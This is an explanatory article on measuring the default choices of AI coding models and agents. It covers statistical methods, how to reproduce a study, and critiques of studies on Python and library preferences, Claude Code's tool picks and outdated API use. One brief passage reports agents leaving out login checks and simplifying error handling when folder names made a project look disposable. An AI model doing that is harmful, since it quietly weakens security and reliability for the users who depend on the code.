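The calculation so far treats the models' answers as unrelated, even though they all received the same prompts. Some prompts probably draw X out of every model. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting the baseline's rate from the suspected model's rate for each prompt:

$$d_i=\hat p_{A,i}-\hat p_{B,i},\qquad SE(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{k}}$$

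where *A* is the suspected model, *B* is the average of the comparison models and *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences. The gap in the example is still 21 points, but its interval depends on how closely the models agree about which prompts call for X. If their underlying rates for each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows from 1 to 41 points to roughly 6 to 36. With a correlation of 0.8, it is roughly 10 to 32. Pairing costs nothing, provided that every model answered the same prompts.

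Pairing also makes additional runs more useful, because it removes some of the variation between prompts but leaves the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests and found that the noise between runs was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a difference typically had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and enough repeated runs. Wang's scores measure correctness, and default choices may behave differently. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.8, doubling the runs reduces the margin from 11 points to 10, while doubling the prompts reduces it to 8.

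### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who measures 20 services will probably find at least one statistically significant gap even if no bias exists. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 services, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and the multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The interval for the gap of 21 points would then be 4 to 38 if the runs were independent. With the design effect of 3.4, it would be −10 to 52, which includes zero, so the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

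Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, where a *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The smallest has to be below 5% divided by 20, the next below 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. For a broad search that will lead to further tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg method may be better, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and misses fewer real differences.

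All of these corrections require counting every comparison made, including those that weren't reported. Someone who looked at 20 services in four programming languages made 80 comparisons, even if they reported only the largest gap. The most convincing approach is to use the first set of runs to find a service with a suspicious gap, then test only that service on new prompts.

### Reproducing a reported bias

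Anyone repeating a test first needs to know what the original tested. The position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most published scores for coding agents measure the model and its harness together but credit the result to the model. Its main evidence is a public ranking for Terminal-Bench, a test made up of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 58.0% of the tasks in the Claude Code harness and 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness, with seven other harnesses in between.

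Different teams submitted these results, so the gap of almost 22 points may partly reflect other differences, such as how much computation each team allowed the model. The gap also measures task completion, not default choices. But if the harness can change success that much, a tester should not assume that it has no effect on which library or service the model chooses. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the company Tessl and built their own harness, accept that scores for whole systems reflect real use, but they object to comparing two such scores as if only the models differed.

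They want every published result to record the model, the harness version, an identifier for the exact environment and the task set version. They also ask for at least one further run that changes something other than the model. For default choices, the record should include the temperature, any reasoning effort setting, the complete prompts and, where possible, the harness's system prompt.

Each run has to start in a clean environment. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The test ran under a user account called `azureuser`, so the word "azure" appeared in every file path and error message. The agent picked Azure, and the testers could not tell whether this was its default or an effect of the account name. Microsoft also observed agents leaving out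 login checks and simplifying error handling when folders had names such as `test` and `poc` (short for "proof of concept"), apparently because the project looked disposable.

The operating system can also affect what a model chooses. When Microsoft gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows, several chose Python or Node.js on Linux but .NET, Microsoft's development platform, on Windows. The article gives no counts for any of these effects, so it is better evidence of what to control for than of how large the effects are.

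Amplifying, the company that published Ong and Vikati's study, draws similar lessons from its own work in *Six boundaries to check when sandboxing coding agents*. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The guide describes six boundaries between a test run and its surroundings, gives practical checks, and explains what a session transcript cannot establish on its own. For example, a transcript may show that an agent used a library but not that an earlier run had left it installed.

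Each run needs a fresh container (an isolated copy of a computer's software) as well as a new session and a restored project. The folder and user names should be neutral, such as `/workspace/project`. The container should have no saved memories, personal settings or files from earlier runs, and the tester should save a list of its contents before and after each run. The tester should also record the container's memory limits. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing pandas, scikit-learn and other large libraries. If little memory is available, the installation fails before the model has written any of the solution. The model might then finish with plain Python, or not finish at all.

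Reruns on other dates show whether the result lasts. Companies can update a model without changing its name, and harnesses often update themselves, so a difference between two dates does not by itself show that the model changed. The comparison models should run on the same days as the suspected one. It also helps to compare two batches of runs from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does in its null test. There is no true difference between these batches, so if they often differ by 15 points, a 15-point gap between two models means little.

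Anyone repeating the test should start with the original wording and harness, then change them one at a time. A useful minimum is two models, each run in the same two harnesses. If one model favours X in both harnesses and the other in neither, the evidence suggests that the preference comes from the model. If both models favour X in the same harness but not in the other, it suggests that the preference comes from the harness. A preference that appears in only one combination of model and harness is still a valid finding for people who use that combination, but it does not support a claim about the model or the harness alone.

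The tester should publish all prompts, raw responses and changed files, including refusals, questions and failed runs, along with the labels and the code that produced them. Others can then apply a different attribution rule without paying for new runs, and they may notice a hint that the original tester missed, such as a user name in a file path.

### Judging a screenshot or an anecdote

A genuine screenshot can show that a model made a choice once. These questions help decide how much more it shows.

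- What else did the model receive? Earlier messages, project files, saved memories and standing instructions usually lie outside the picture.
- Which model and harness produced it, and when? The name of a chat service or coding agent is not enough.
- Does the code use the option, or does the response only mention it?
- How many times did the person try? An option with a pick rate of 10% has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent runs. Across thousands of users, even very rare choices will appear, and people tend to post the surprising ones.
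- What do other models do with the same prompt? If they pick X in 41% of runs, a single picture of one model picking X is unremarkable.
- Does the choice survive a rewording of the prompt?
- What standard does the choice depart from? Without one, "it always uses Python" is not yet a claim of bias.
- Does the claim concern the model or the whole agent? A screenshot from a coding agent rarely separates them.
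- Does the person making the claim have something to sell? Amplifying, for instance, sells products that help the makers of developer tools improve how agents find and use those tools. This does not make its results wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the raw outputs.
- Can someone else run it? If the full prompt is available, a few fresh runs on several models will often settle more than a long argument about the picture.

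## Testing the choice of programming language and library

When a request names neither a language nor a library, models have often answered in Python with a few well-known libraries. Much of the evidence comes from Twist and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and the open-weight models Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. According to the paper, these models were released between November 2022 and November 2024, so the results describe an older generation. Each model ran at its default temperature, without a system prompt.

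### Which libraries the models used

Each model answered each of the 525 filtered BigCodeBench tasks three times. BigCodeBench is a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions. Each model was also asked 100 times to write the initial code for each of five Python projects: a database, a neural network, a web scraper, a web server and a distributed computing project, which spreads work over several machines.

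On the benchmark tasks, every model's three most used libraries were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions to the same tasks. This count therefore does not show that the models' choices were unusually narrow, although Twist and colleagues read it as a lack of diversity because more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

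Comparing libraries that do similar jobs is more informative:

| Job | Most used | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tables | pandas: 58% of tasks | Polars: none |
| Drawing charts | Matplotlib: 57% of tasks | Plotly: one task |
| Web server project | Flask: 88% of responses | FastAPI: 9% |
| Distributed computing project | Dask: 52% of responses | Ray: 16%, Celery: 0.4% |

Twist and colleagues chose the alternatives because these libraries were gaining stars, a kind of public bookmark, faster on the code-hosting site GitHub, though they accept that stars are an imperfect measure. They also conclude that models favour older libraries, but Celery dates from 2009 and Dask from 2015, so age doesn't explain every row. The averages also hide differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% against 39%), while five of the eight models never used FastAPI.

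The instruction to use an external library could have inflated these numbers, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with softer wordings. When the prompt made the library optional or didn't mention libraries, the same few remained the most used, and their use did not fall substantially. Only an instruction to use the standard library "unless strictly necessary" clearly reduced their use. The original instruction therefore did not create the preference, at least in these two models.

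### How often was NumPy unnecessary?

Twist and colleagues report in their abstract that models use libraries such as NumPy needlessly in up to 45% of cases. In the body of the paper, they report that models used NumPy in 192 of 305 tasks (63%), but this percentage has a different denominator from the 45% figure.

Of the 525 reference solutions, 220 use NumPy and 305 do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported NumPy in at least one response to 340 tasks, and 152 of these were among the 305. From these counts a tester can ask three questions:

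| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When Sonnet used NumPy, how often did the reference solution not use it? | 152 / 340 | 45% |
| When the reference solution did not use NumPy, how often did Sonnet use it? | 152 / 305 | 50% |
| When the reference solution did not use NumPy, how often did any of the models use it? | 192 / 305 | 63% |

The abstract's figure is for the first question, on which the eight models range from 35% to 45%. The count of 192 tasks appears to be for the third, because the highest count for any single model is 165, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Pooling the models makes overuse look more common than it was in any one of them, since a single import among 24 responses is enough to count a task.

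The second question is the most useful for assessing a claim of bias, because it covers only the tasks on which NumPy seems unnecessary. The share of these tasks on which a model used NumPy in at least one of three responses ranges from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM to 54% for Haiku. The share of individual responses that used NumPy may be lower.

A reference solution is also only one way to solve a task, so its lack of NumPy does not prove that NumPy is a poor choice. One task is to fill a dictionary with lists of random integers and compute each list's mean. Python's built-in modules can do this, but the prompt required an external library, so a model that followed the instruction had to import a library the task didn't need. A fairer test of overuse would leave out that requirement and have programmers judge whether the library improved the code.

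### Python where speed matters

To test the choice of language, Twist and colleagues used up to 200 tasks from each of six collections, after removing any that named a language. Over the six collections combined, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. On AixBench, a collection of descriptions taken from comments in Java code, the share was only 39% to 78%, and the two Claude models used Java more often than Python. The vocabulary of these descriptions probably hinted at Java.

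Python is a reasonable choice for most short exercises. The researchers therefore also wrote five project requests for which they considered it a poor one:

- a high-performance web server for many simultaneous requests
- a modern cross-platform application with a graphical interface
- a low-latency trading platform
- a high-performance library for running tasks in parallel
- a command-line application for system-level programming

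Programs written in languages such as C++ and Rust usually run faster than Python programs because these languages compile to machine code in advance and give more control over memory. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, so the paper's 58% is a share of combinations, not of programs. JavaScript was the most used in eight combinations, and no model used Rust in any of the 4,000 requests. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used Java in 63% of responses, C++ in 30% and Python in 7%.

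How serious this is depends on the project. The prompt for a graphical interface has no speed requirement, and many such programs run well in Python. Each prompt was also limited to "the initial code", and a team might sensibly write a first version in Python and replace the slow parts later. Python is harder to defend for the trading platform because that prompt includes a requirement for low latency (very short delays).

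Qwen-2.5-Coder gave inconsistent results for the parallel library. In the main experiment, it used C++ in all 100 responses. When the researchers repeated the request to study temperature, it used Python in 56% to 69% of responses and C++ in the rest. The second test used temperatures both above and below the original setting, so temperature alone probably does not explain the difference. The company hosting the model may have changed something between the runs.

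These percentages should not be applied to current models without a new test. A tester could start with the five published requests and add requests for many more projects, because five hand-picked projects are weak evidence about software in general. Running each request on both Linux and Windows would show whether the operating system affects the choice of language, as it did in Microsoft's tests.

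### When the recommendation and the code disagree

For these five projects, a model's top recommendation rarely matched the language it used most (seven of 40 combinations). Twist and colleagues also compared the full rankings, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of options and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. The version they used allows for ties:

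$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n-t_1)(n-t_2)}}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, *D* is the number in opposite orders, and *n* is the total number of pairs. The symbols *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

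In the paper's web server example, GPT-4o-mini recommended twelve languages, starting with Go, Rust and JavaScript in that order and placing Python eighth. In its code, it used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%, and the other nine languages tie for last place. Twelve languages make 66 pairs, of which 36 are tied in the ranking by use. Of the remaining 30, 22 are in the same order in both rankings and eight are not, so tau is (22 − 8) / √(66 × 30), or about 0.31. Tau is positive even though the model rarely used Go, its first recommendation.

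None of the 40 correlations for languages was statistically significant, and only nine of the 40 for libraries were, with values between 0.41 and 0.73. The researchers conclude that consistency is low for both, which seems too strong for libraries. Every model recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and used it in at least 99% of responses, yet none of the eight correlations for that project was significant. When a model uses only one or two libraries, there is almost no ranking of use to compare with its recommendations. The match between the top recommendation and the most used option is easier to interpret, and it shows much clearer disagreement for languages than for libraries.

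The models had the relevant knowledge. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder the same five projects with an added instruction to think step by step about the language, to double-check the choice, or to rank suitable languages before writing code. The most used language matched the top recommendation in 23 of 30 cases, compared with three of ten under the original prompts. For the trading platform, asking for a ranking first raised GPT-4o-mini's use of C++ from 0% to 100%. Because a recommendation earlier in a conversation can change the code that follows, testers comparing the two should collect them in separate sessions.

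### The defence of popular defaults

A popular library usually has good documentation, active maintainers and many users who have already run into the common problems. A colleague who inherits the code is also more likely to know it. These are good reasons for a model to choose pandas over a little-known alternative, especially for a user who can't judge the difference. Another argument is that models write code more reliably with popular languages and libraries, a claim researchers have tested.

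*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. The models were asked to solve each problem in nine programming languages, for a total of 135,495 requests. The table shows, for five of the languages, the share of programs that the judge accepted on the first submission.

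| Model | Python | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 77% | 71% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 50% | 52% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 56% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 39% | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Models did far worse in Erlang and Racket, the two rare languages. Most of those failures were programs that did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it could run. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 2,824 such programs in Erlang. Some may have failed because of how the researchers extracted the code or the format the judge expected, so a sample would be worth checking by hand.

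The evidence is weaker for languages in the middle of the popularity rankings. Gu and colleagues conclude that popularity predicts success better than a model's capability does, but DeepSeek-V3 solved more problems in Rust than GPT-4o-mini did in Python. DeepSeek-V3 also did better in Go and Rust than in C (68%), although C is more popular than either. The paper's average gaps between popular and less popular languages also warrant caution. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper states a gap of 44.8 points, but the gap calculated from the success rates for the nine languages is 28 points.

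Gu and colleagues tested how coding agents work with different frameworks, which give an application a ready-made structure. The agents built 17 applications, such as a library system and a parking payment record, with six combinations of tools. The agents were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5. The experimenter helped only by passing error messages back to the agent until the application worked or the agent ran out of attempts. With common combinations such as React and Express, agents finished most applications, often within one to three attempts. With less common ones, such as SolidJS and the Rust framework Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. In eight further tasks, agents typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools and often needed five to ten with niche ones.

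These results support the defence for rare technologies, but they do not justify every popular default. GPT-4o-mini, which is in both studies, solved 42.0% of the LeetCode problems in Python and 41.7% in C++. It ranked C++ first for a low-latency trading platform but wrote the platform in Python every time. C++ could still have been the riskier choice, because a trading platform is much larger than a LeetCode exercise, but these success rates give no reason to prefer Python. The model solved only 24% of the problems in Rust, so Rust would be harder to recommend to its users.

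More recent agents do not show a consistent advantage for Python either. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents large changes to make in existing software. On average, they passed 31.7% of the tests for the requested changes in Python, 46.3% in Rust, 48.5% in C and C++, and 6.0% in Java. But the best agent fully completed 32.0% of the Python tasks, while the best results for Rust, Java, Go, and C and C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%. The tasks differed between languages, so neither comparison isolates the language's effect.

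In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) controlled for difficulty and ran five models on 100 problems in each of four languages. Agents used significantly more tokens in OCaml, Rust and Java than in Python, with the largest effect in OCaml, partly because in unfamiliar languages they repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile. Wu and colleagues describe current agents as very effective in a variety of languages, so the penalty in common languages may now be more one of extra tokens than of failure.

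There is less evidence about individual libraries. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) covers 170 libraries and six models, and reports that quality scores for code written with libraries that do similar jobs differ by up to 84%, though the typical gap is smaller. This shows that a library's merits and a model's ability to use it can differ a great deal, so a tester should measure both before calling a choice poor.

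### Outdated interfaces

A model can choose a suitable library and still use it in an outdated way. A library's interface, or API, is the set of functions and commands that other programs use. When maintainers want to replace part of the API, they usually deprecate it first, which means that it still works for a while, but they advise against using it and may later remove it. For example, pandas 2.0 removed the `append` method for adding rows to a table, and programs now use `concat` instead. Code that uses `append` this way fails on version 2.0 or later, even though it runs on older versions.

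Two papers on correcting this problem, *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), cite an earlier finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API calls were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and such rates depend heavily on the functions tested. Testing functions with known replacements will give a much higher rate than sampling everyday code.

Developers are slow to update their code too. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that they eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses, so public code still contains many old calls. It is therefore better to compare a model's defaults with current documentation, because a comparison with typical human code could make an outdated default look normal.

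Access to that documentation does not always solve the problem. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, Claude Code kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, even though the project's files contained the updated documentation and instructions. It also went back to outdated research libraries when the prompt set explicit version requirements. The account gives no counts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

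To measure how often a model uses deprecated functions, a tester can list functions that a library has replaced, write requests that call for what they do without naming them, and run the resulting code with a recorded version of the library. Many libraries print a warning when a program calls a deprecated function. The tester should separate changes made before the model's training cutoff from later ones, since the model has no information about later changes unless someone supplies the documentation. It also helps to separate calls that only produce a warning from calls that no longer work, which are a much bigger problem for the user.

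### Could these defaults narrow the choice of software?

Gu and colleagues argue that AI will make popular technologies more popular, an instance of the "Matthew effect", in which the rich get richer. They reason that models write more reliable code with common languages and frameworks because they were trained on more examples of them. Developers would then prefer those technologies and publish more code that uses them, providing more examples for the next models. Twist and colleagues warn of a similar cycle.

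Gu and colleagues measured only the first part, how reliably models write code in each technology. Their prompts named the language or framework, so the tests could not show which one a model would choose. They nevertheless claim that models "disproportionately favored" Python and JavaScript even where other tools suited the task better. They did not follow developers, measure adoption or train later models on the resulting code. They acknowledge that how much AI adds to the existing imbalance remains an open question, and that teams also weigh other factors, such as how fast the program runs.

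Changes in which languages developers use offer only partial support. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* reports that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in 2025 to become the most used language on the site. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds, which lets a tool catch some errors before the program runs. Idan Gazit, who leads GitHub's research group, attributes part of the rise to developers wanting a quick check on AI-generated code. That would be a reason to move away from Python even if models write it well. Usage figures alone can't confirm his explanation, and GitHub sells an AI coding assistant.

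Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, compared 12,794 projects that began after late August 2025 with 127,670 older ones. They found traces of coding agents in at least 72% of the new projects and 26% of the older ones. Among the projects with such traces, Rust's share increased most from the older group to the new one. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript also had larger shares in the new group, while Java, C, C++, C# and Kotlin had smaller ones.

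The growth of Rust and the decline of Java, which models write well in the LeetCode test, are hard to reconcile with a simple loop in which the most common languages always become more common. But the comparison does not show whether a person or an agent chose the language. Older projects also reflect the preferences of earlier years, so some of the change might have happened without AI.

The libraries that AI models choose appear much more varied in existing projects than in the benchmark tasks. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to 1,832 projects. The agents imported 3,988 distinct external libraries, including 948 in Python. Twist and Zhang suggest that the project's context and the agent's greater autonomy encourage a wider choice.

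Differences between the projects could account for most of this variety. Only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project did not already require, so the agents were mostly using libraries that people had already chosen. The 2,128 additions were still quite varied, with 1,119 distinct libraries, but much of that variety came from a small number of changes that created entire projects. A model's defaults can have the most influence in a new project, and a count of libraries across many projects cannot show whether agents keep making the same choice when they start similar ones.

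## Testing which development tools a coding agent installs

When a chat model suggests a library, the user still has to install it. A coding agent can add the library to the project's dependencies (the outside software it needs), write the imports and set up the connection in one go. A dependency often needs further packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists bugs, slower performance, security flaws and continuing maintenance among the possible drawbacks of adding one. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the plan for an experiment on agents' settings, warns that an agent that favours certain libraries spreads their risks as well as their benefits across many projects.

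Different tools leave different evidence of an installation. Installing a library usually adds a line to a file such as `package.json` or `pyproject.toml`. A hosted service may leave only a web address and a setting for a secret key. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and releases automatically, is set up with a file in the folder `.github/workflows` rather than installed as a package. Code written from scratch leaves new files and perhaps no new dependency. A tester should compare the project before and after each run, then check that the new code uses whatever the agent added.

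Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add dependencies to established projects, and they suggest that trouble installing packages may be part of the reason.

### The Claude Code study

The main evidence comes from *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, which Ong and Vikati published in February 2026. They used four starter projects: a Next.js project-management service, a data-processing service built with the Python framework FastAPI, a React invoicing application, and a Node.js command-line tool.

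The test used 100 prompts, five for each of 20 categories of tool. Not every category suited every project, so the four projects received 100, 65, 85 and 20 of the prompts respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each answered all 270 combinations of project and prompt three times, for a total of 2,430 responses. All runs used version 2.1.39 of Claude Code, and the researchers restored the project's files after every prompt.

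A separate Claude Code process read each response and found a main pick in 2,073 of them (85.3%). The table gives some of the results, with the study's 95% Wilson intervals.

| Decision | Most common pick | Count | Pick rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and releases | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 | 93.8% | 89.0–96.6% |
| Payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 | 91.4% | 82.5–96.0% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 64 of 71 | 90.1% | 81.0–95.1% |
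| Feature flags | Code from scratch | 55 of 80 | 68.8% | 57.9–77.8% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | Sentry | 101 of 160 | 63.1% | 55.4–70.2% |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 73 of 125 | 58.4% | 49.6–66.7% |
| Package manager | pnpm | 76 of 135 | 56.3% | 47.9–64.4% |
| User login | Code from scratch | 52 of 109 | 47.7% | 38.6–57.0% |

Feature flags let developers turn parts of an application on or off without a new release. Companies such as LaunchDarkly sell them as a service, but Claude Code usually wrote its own.

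Twenty-three responses mentioned the data-management library Redux, but none of the 88 usable ones picked it. The Wilson interval for its pick rate still extends to about 4%. Jest, a testing tool, was the main pick in only 7 of 171 responses but a recommended alternative in 31. A very low pick rate therefore does not mean that a tool was missing from the training data.

Three runs of the same prompt gave the same pick in 73% of cases and three different picks in 2.5%. Across phrasings, the average stability was 76%, though the study's figures for individual categories average at most 74%. All five phrasings led to the same top pick in six categories, including payments and databases. In five other categories, including caching, at most two phrasings led to the same top pick.

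### How well the findings hold up

Ong and Vikati write that they recorded what Claude Code installed, but their labels come from the text of its responses and so also count tools it only recommended. In one run that Amplifying later quoted as an example of choosing Redis, a fast data store, Sonnet 4.5 had installed nothing and only asked for permission to edit the files. Researchers could use the responses in Amplifying's public dataset, *What Claude Code Picks*, to separate recommendations from installations.

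Some picks follow from the project Claude Code was working on. It always picked FastAPI for the interface of the FastAPI project, a result Ong and Vikati call tautological. The project may also partly explain the result for GitHub Actions, which one quoted response recommends because the project is "already on GitHub".

The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat every response as independent. For package managers, repeated runs of a prompt nearly always agreed, and each of the three models picked pnpm in exactly 60% of responses in both the Next.js and the React project. This is probably because three of the five phrasings almost always led to pnpm and the other two did not. If so, the pick rate mostly reflects which phrasings the researchers happened to write.

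For feature flags, the 80 usable responses come from 15 combinations of phrasing and project. If responses to the same combination had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier invented example, the interval would widen from 58–78% to about 48–84%.

Using Claude to label Claude's own responses could introduce errors that favour particular answers. Ong and Vikati checked 50 labels by hand and found that about 85% were accurate. They also checked 50 responses labelled as custom code and found that about 80% really were. At that rate, roughly 200 of the 252 custom picks would be real, which is still more than the 152 picks for GitHub Actions. But ranking the two together is not very informative, because GitHub Actions could be picked in only one category and custom code could be picked in all of them.

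The study's headline that agents "build, not buy" overstates its results. Custom code made up only 12% of all picks. It appeared in 12 categories but was the most common pick in just three: feature flags, user login and real-time updates. Code labeled "custom" could still use outside packages. The login code for the Python project used the libraries passlib and python-jose and avoided only a hosted login service. For feature flags, 55 of the 135 responses had no clear pick, so custom code accounts for 69% of usable responses but 41% of all responses.

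The claim that the three models chose the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories also overstates their agreement. Ong and Vikati say they compared models within each language's ecosystem and found real disagreement only in caching and real-time updates. But their own tables show that, for the same JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 favoured Prisma as the database library and Opus 4.6 favoured Drizzle. Counting each combination of project and category separately, the three models had the same top pick in 38 of 54 cases, or 70%.

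Even an accurate pick rate does not measure how good a tool is. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Claude Code rarely picked Redux or Jest, though both are widely used. But the study did not test whether Zustand, which Claude Code usually picked over Redux, served these projects better. A tester could ask the agent to build the same feature with each library and compare the results.

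Amplifying's commercial interest matters most for its claims about the market, which the study did not measure. It offers private versions of these tests to companies that make developer tools and advertises "prioritized playbooks" for them on its home page, so it benefits if those companies believe that agents' choices will decide their sales.

### Codex and Python tools

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) tests whether these defaults are specific to Claude Code by giving the same 60 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to Codex with GPT-5.3. The test covered 12 categories and five projects, with 735 responses per agent. A pattern-matching program labelled the responses, and a spot check suggested it was about 90% accurate. A full manual review then changed 224 of the 1,470 labels, about 15%.

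Claude Code and Codex had the same top pick in seven categories. It was custom code in six of them and Grafana, a tool for viewing and searching logs, in the other. Custom code made up 33% of Claude Code's picks and 28% of Codex's, so writing features from scratch is not unique to Claude. For controlling what users may do, custom code was the top pick in four of the five projects, but in the Ruby on Rails project both agents usually picked an existing library, Pundit.

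Claude Code picked Twilio for text messages and notifications in 59% of responses, compared with 25% for Codex. Some other differences are too small to matter. For search, for example, both agents most often picked custom code and PostgreSQL's built-in search, in opposite orders but only a couple of responses apart. The largest gap, discussed in the next section, involves a product owned by the maker of one of the agents.

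These differences are between whole agents, so a model's training is only one possible cause. Codex's quoted answers often cite web pages, while Claude Code's do not, so web search may have affected the picks. In one quoted run, Codex wrote its own permission system and noted that it could not reach the npm registry, the main source of JavaScript packages. A blocked network could lead an agent to write custom code, so both agents need the same working access to packages. Ong also counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote an implementation, regardless of the tools its text mentioned, so the count could miss a library that the code imports.

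The two studies calculate their percentages from different sets of responses. In the February study, Opus 4.6 built its own feature flags in 78% of usable responses. In the Codex comparison, it did so in 41% of all successful responses. Counted the same way, the February figure is 18 of 45, or 40%. The close match could be a coincidence, because the prompts and projects differed.

*The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found much more agreement on Python tools. It tested the same two agents on three Python projects, with five prompts in each of seven categories and three runs of each prompt, for 630 responses. Two tools made by the company Astral received 75% of the picks: Ruff, which checks and formats code, and uv, which manages packages and Python versions. Each agent picked Ruff in all 45 of its responses about checking code. For managing packages, Claude Code always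 picked uv, and Codex picked it in 86% of usable responses.

The 75% figure depends on the choice of categories, since Ruff and uv were candidates in six of the seven. Several prompts also asked for the "best", "modern" or "fastest" option, and Ong and Vikati say this wording tends to favour these tools. In the seventh category, type checking (finding code that uses the wrong kind of data), Claude Code picked mypy in 80% of responses, while Codex was almost evenly split between Pyright and mypy.

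Recording only one main pick per answer also made the agents appear to disagree when asked to set up a project. Claude Code more often named Ruff first and Codex more often named uv first, but most answers included both. Counting the two tools as separate decisions would make the agents look more alike.

### What changed between model releases

*What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeats the February test on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with the same prompts and projects. Amplifying found that custom code had become about twice as common:

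| Model | Custom code as a share of usable picks |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% |

Custom code also rose as a share of all 810 responses per model, from 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 20.1% for Fable 5, so the increase does not come from a change in the number of unusable responses. The size of the increase varied by category. Custom code rose from 0% to 57% of picks for caching and from 12% to 42% for monitoring, but only from 32% to 34% for email and from 66% to 71% for feature flags.

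Amplifying attributes the change to more capable models being able to build more themselves. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both have training data up to January 2026, and Amplifying calls their similarity its strongest evidence that the change is shared across a generation of models. But it tested the older models in February and the newer ones in June, and the later report does not give a Claude Code version. A change in the harness could have affected both newer models. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the June setup would help separate the two explanations.

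The setting may encourage custom code too. In one response, Fable 5 said it built its own login system because Supabase, a hosted database and login service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". A developer who already has an account might get a different answer. About a third of the custom builds (53 of 163) mention a product that could replace them later, and all 16 custom caches mention Redis. Fable 5 justified one of these caches by noting that the application ran as a single process. That seems reasonable for a starter project, so the choice is hard to call biased if bias is judged by what the task needs.

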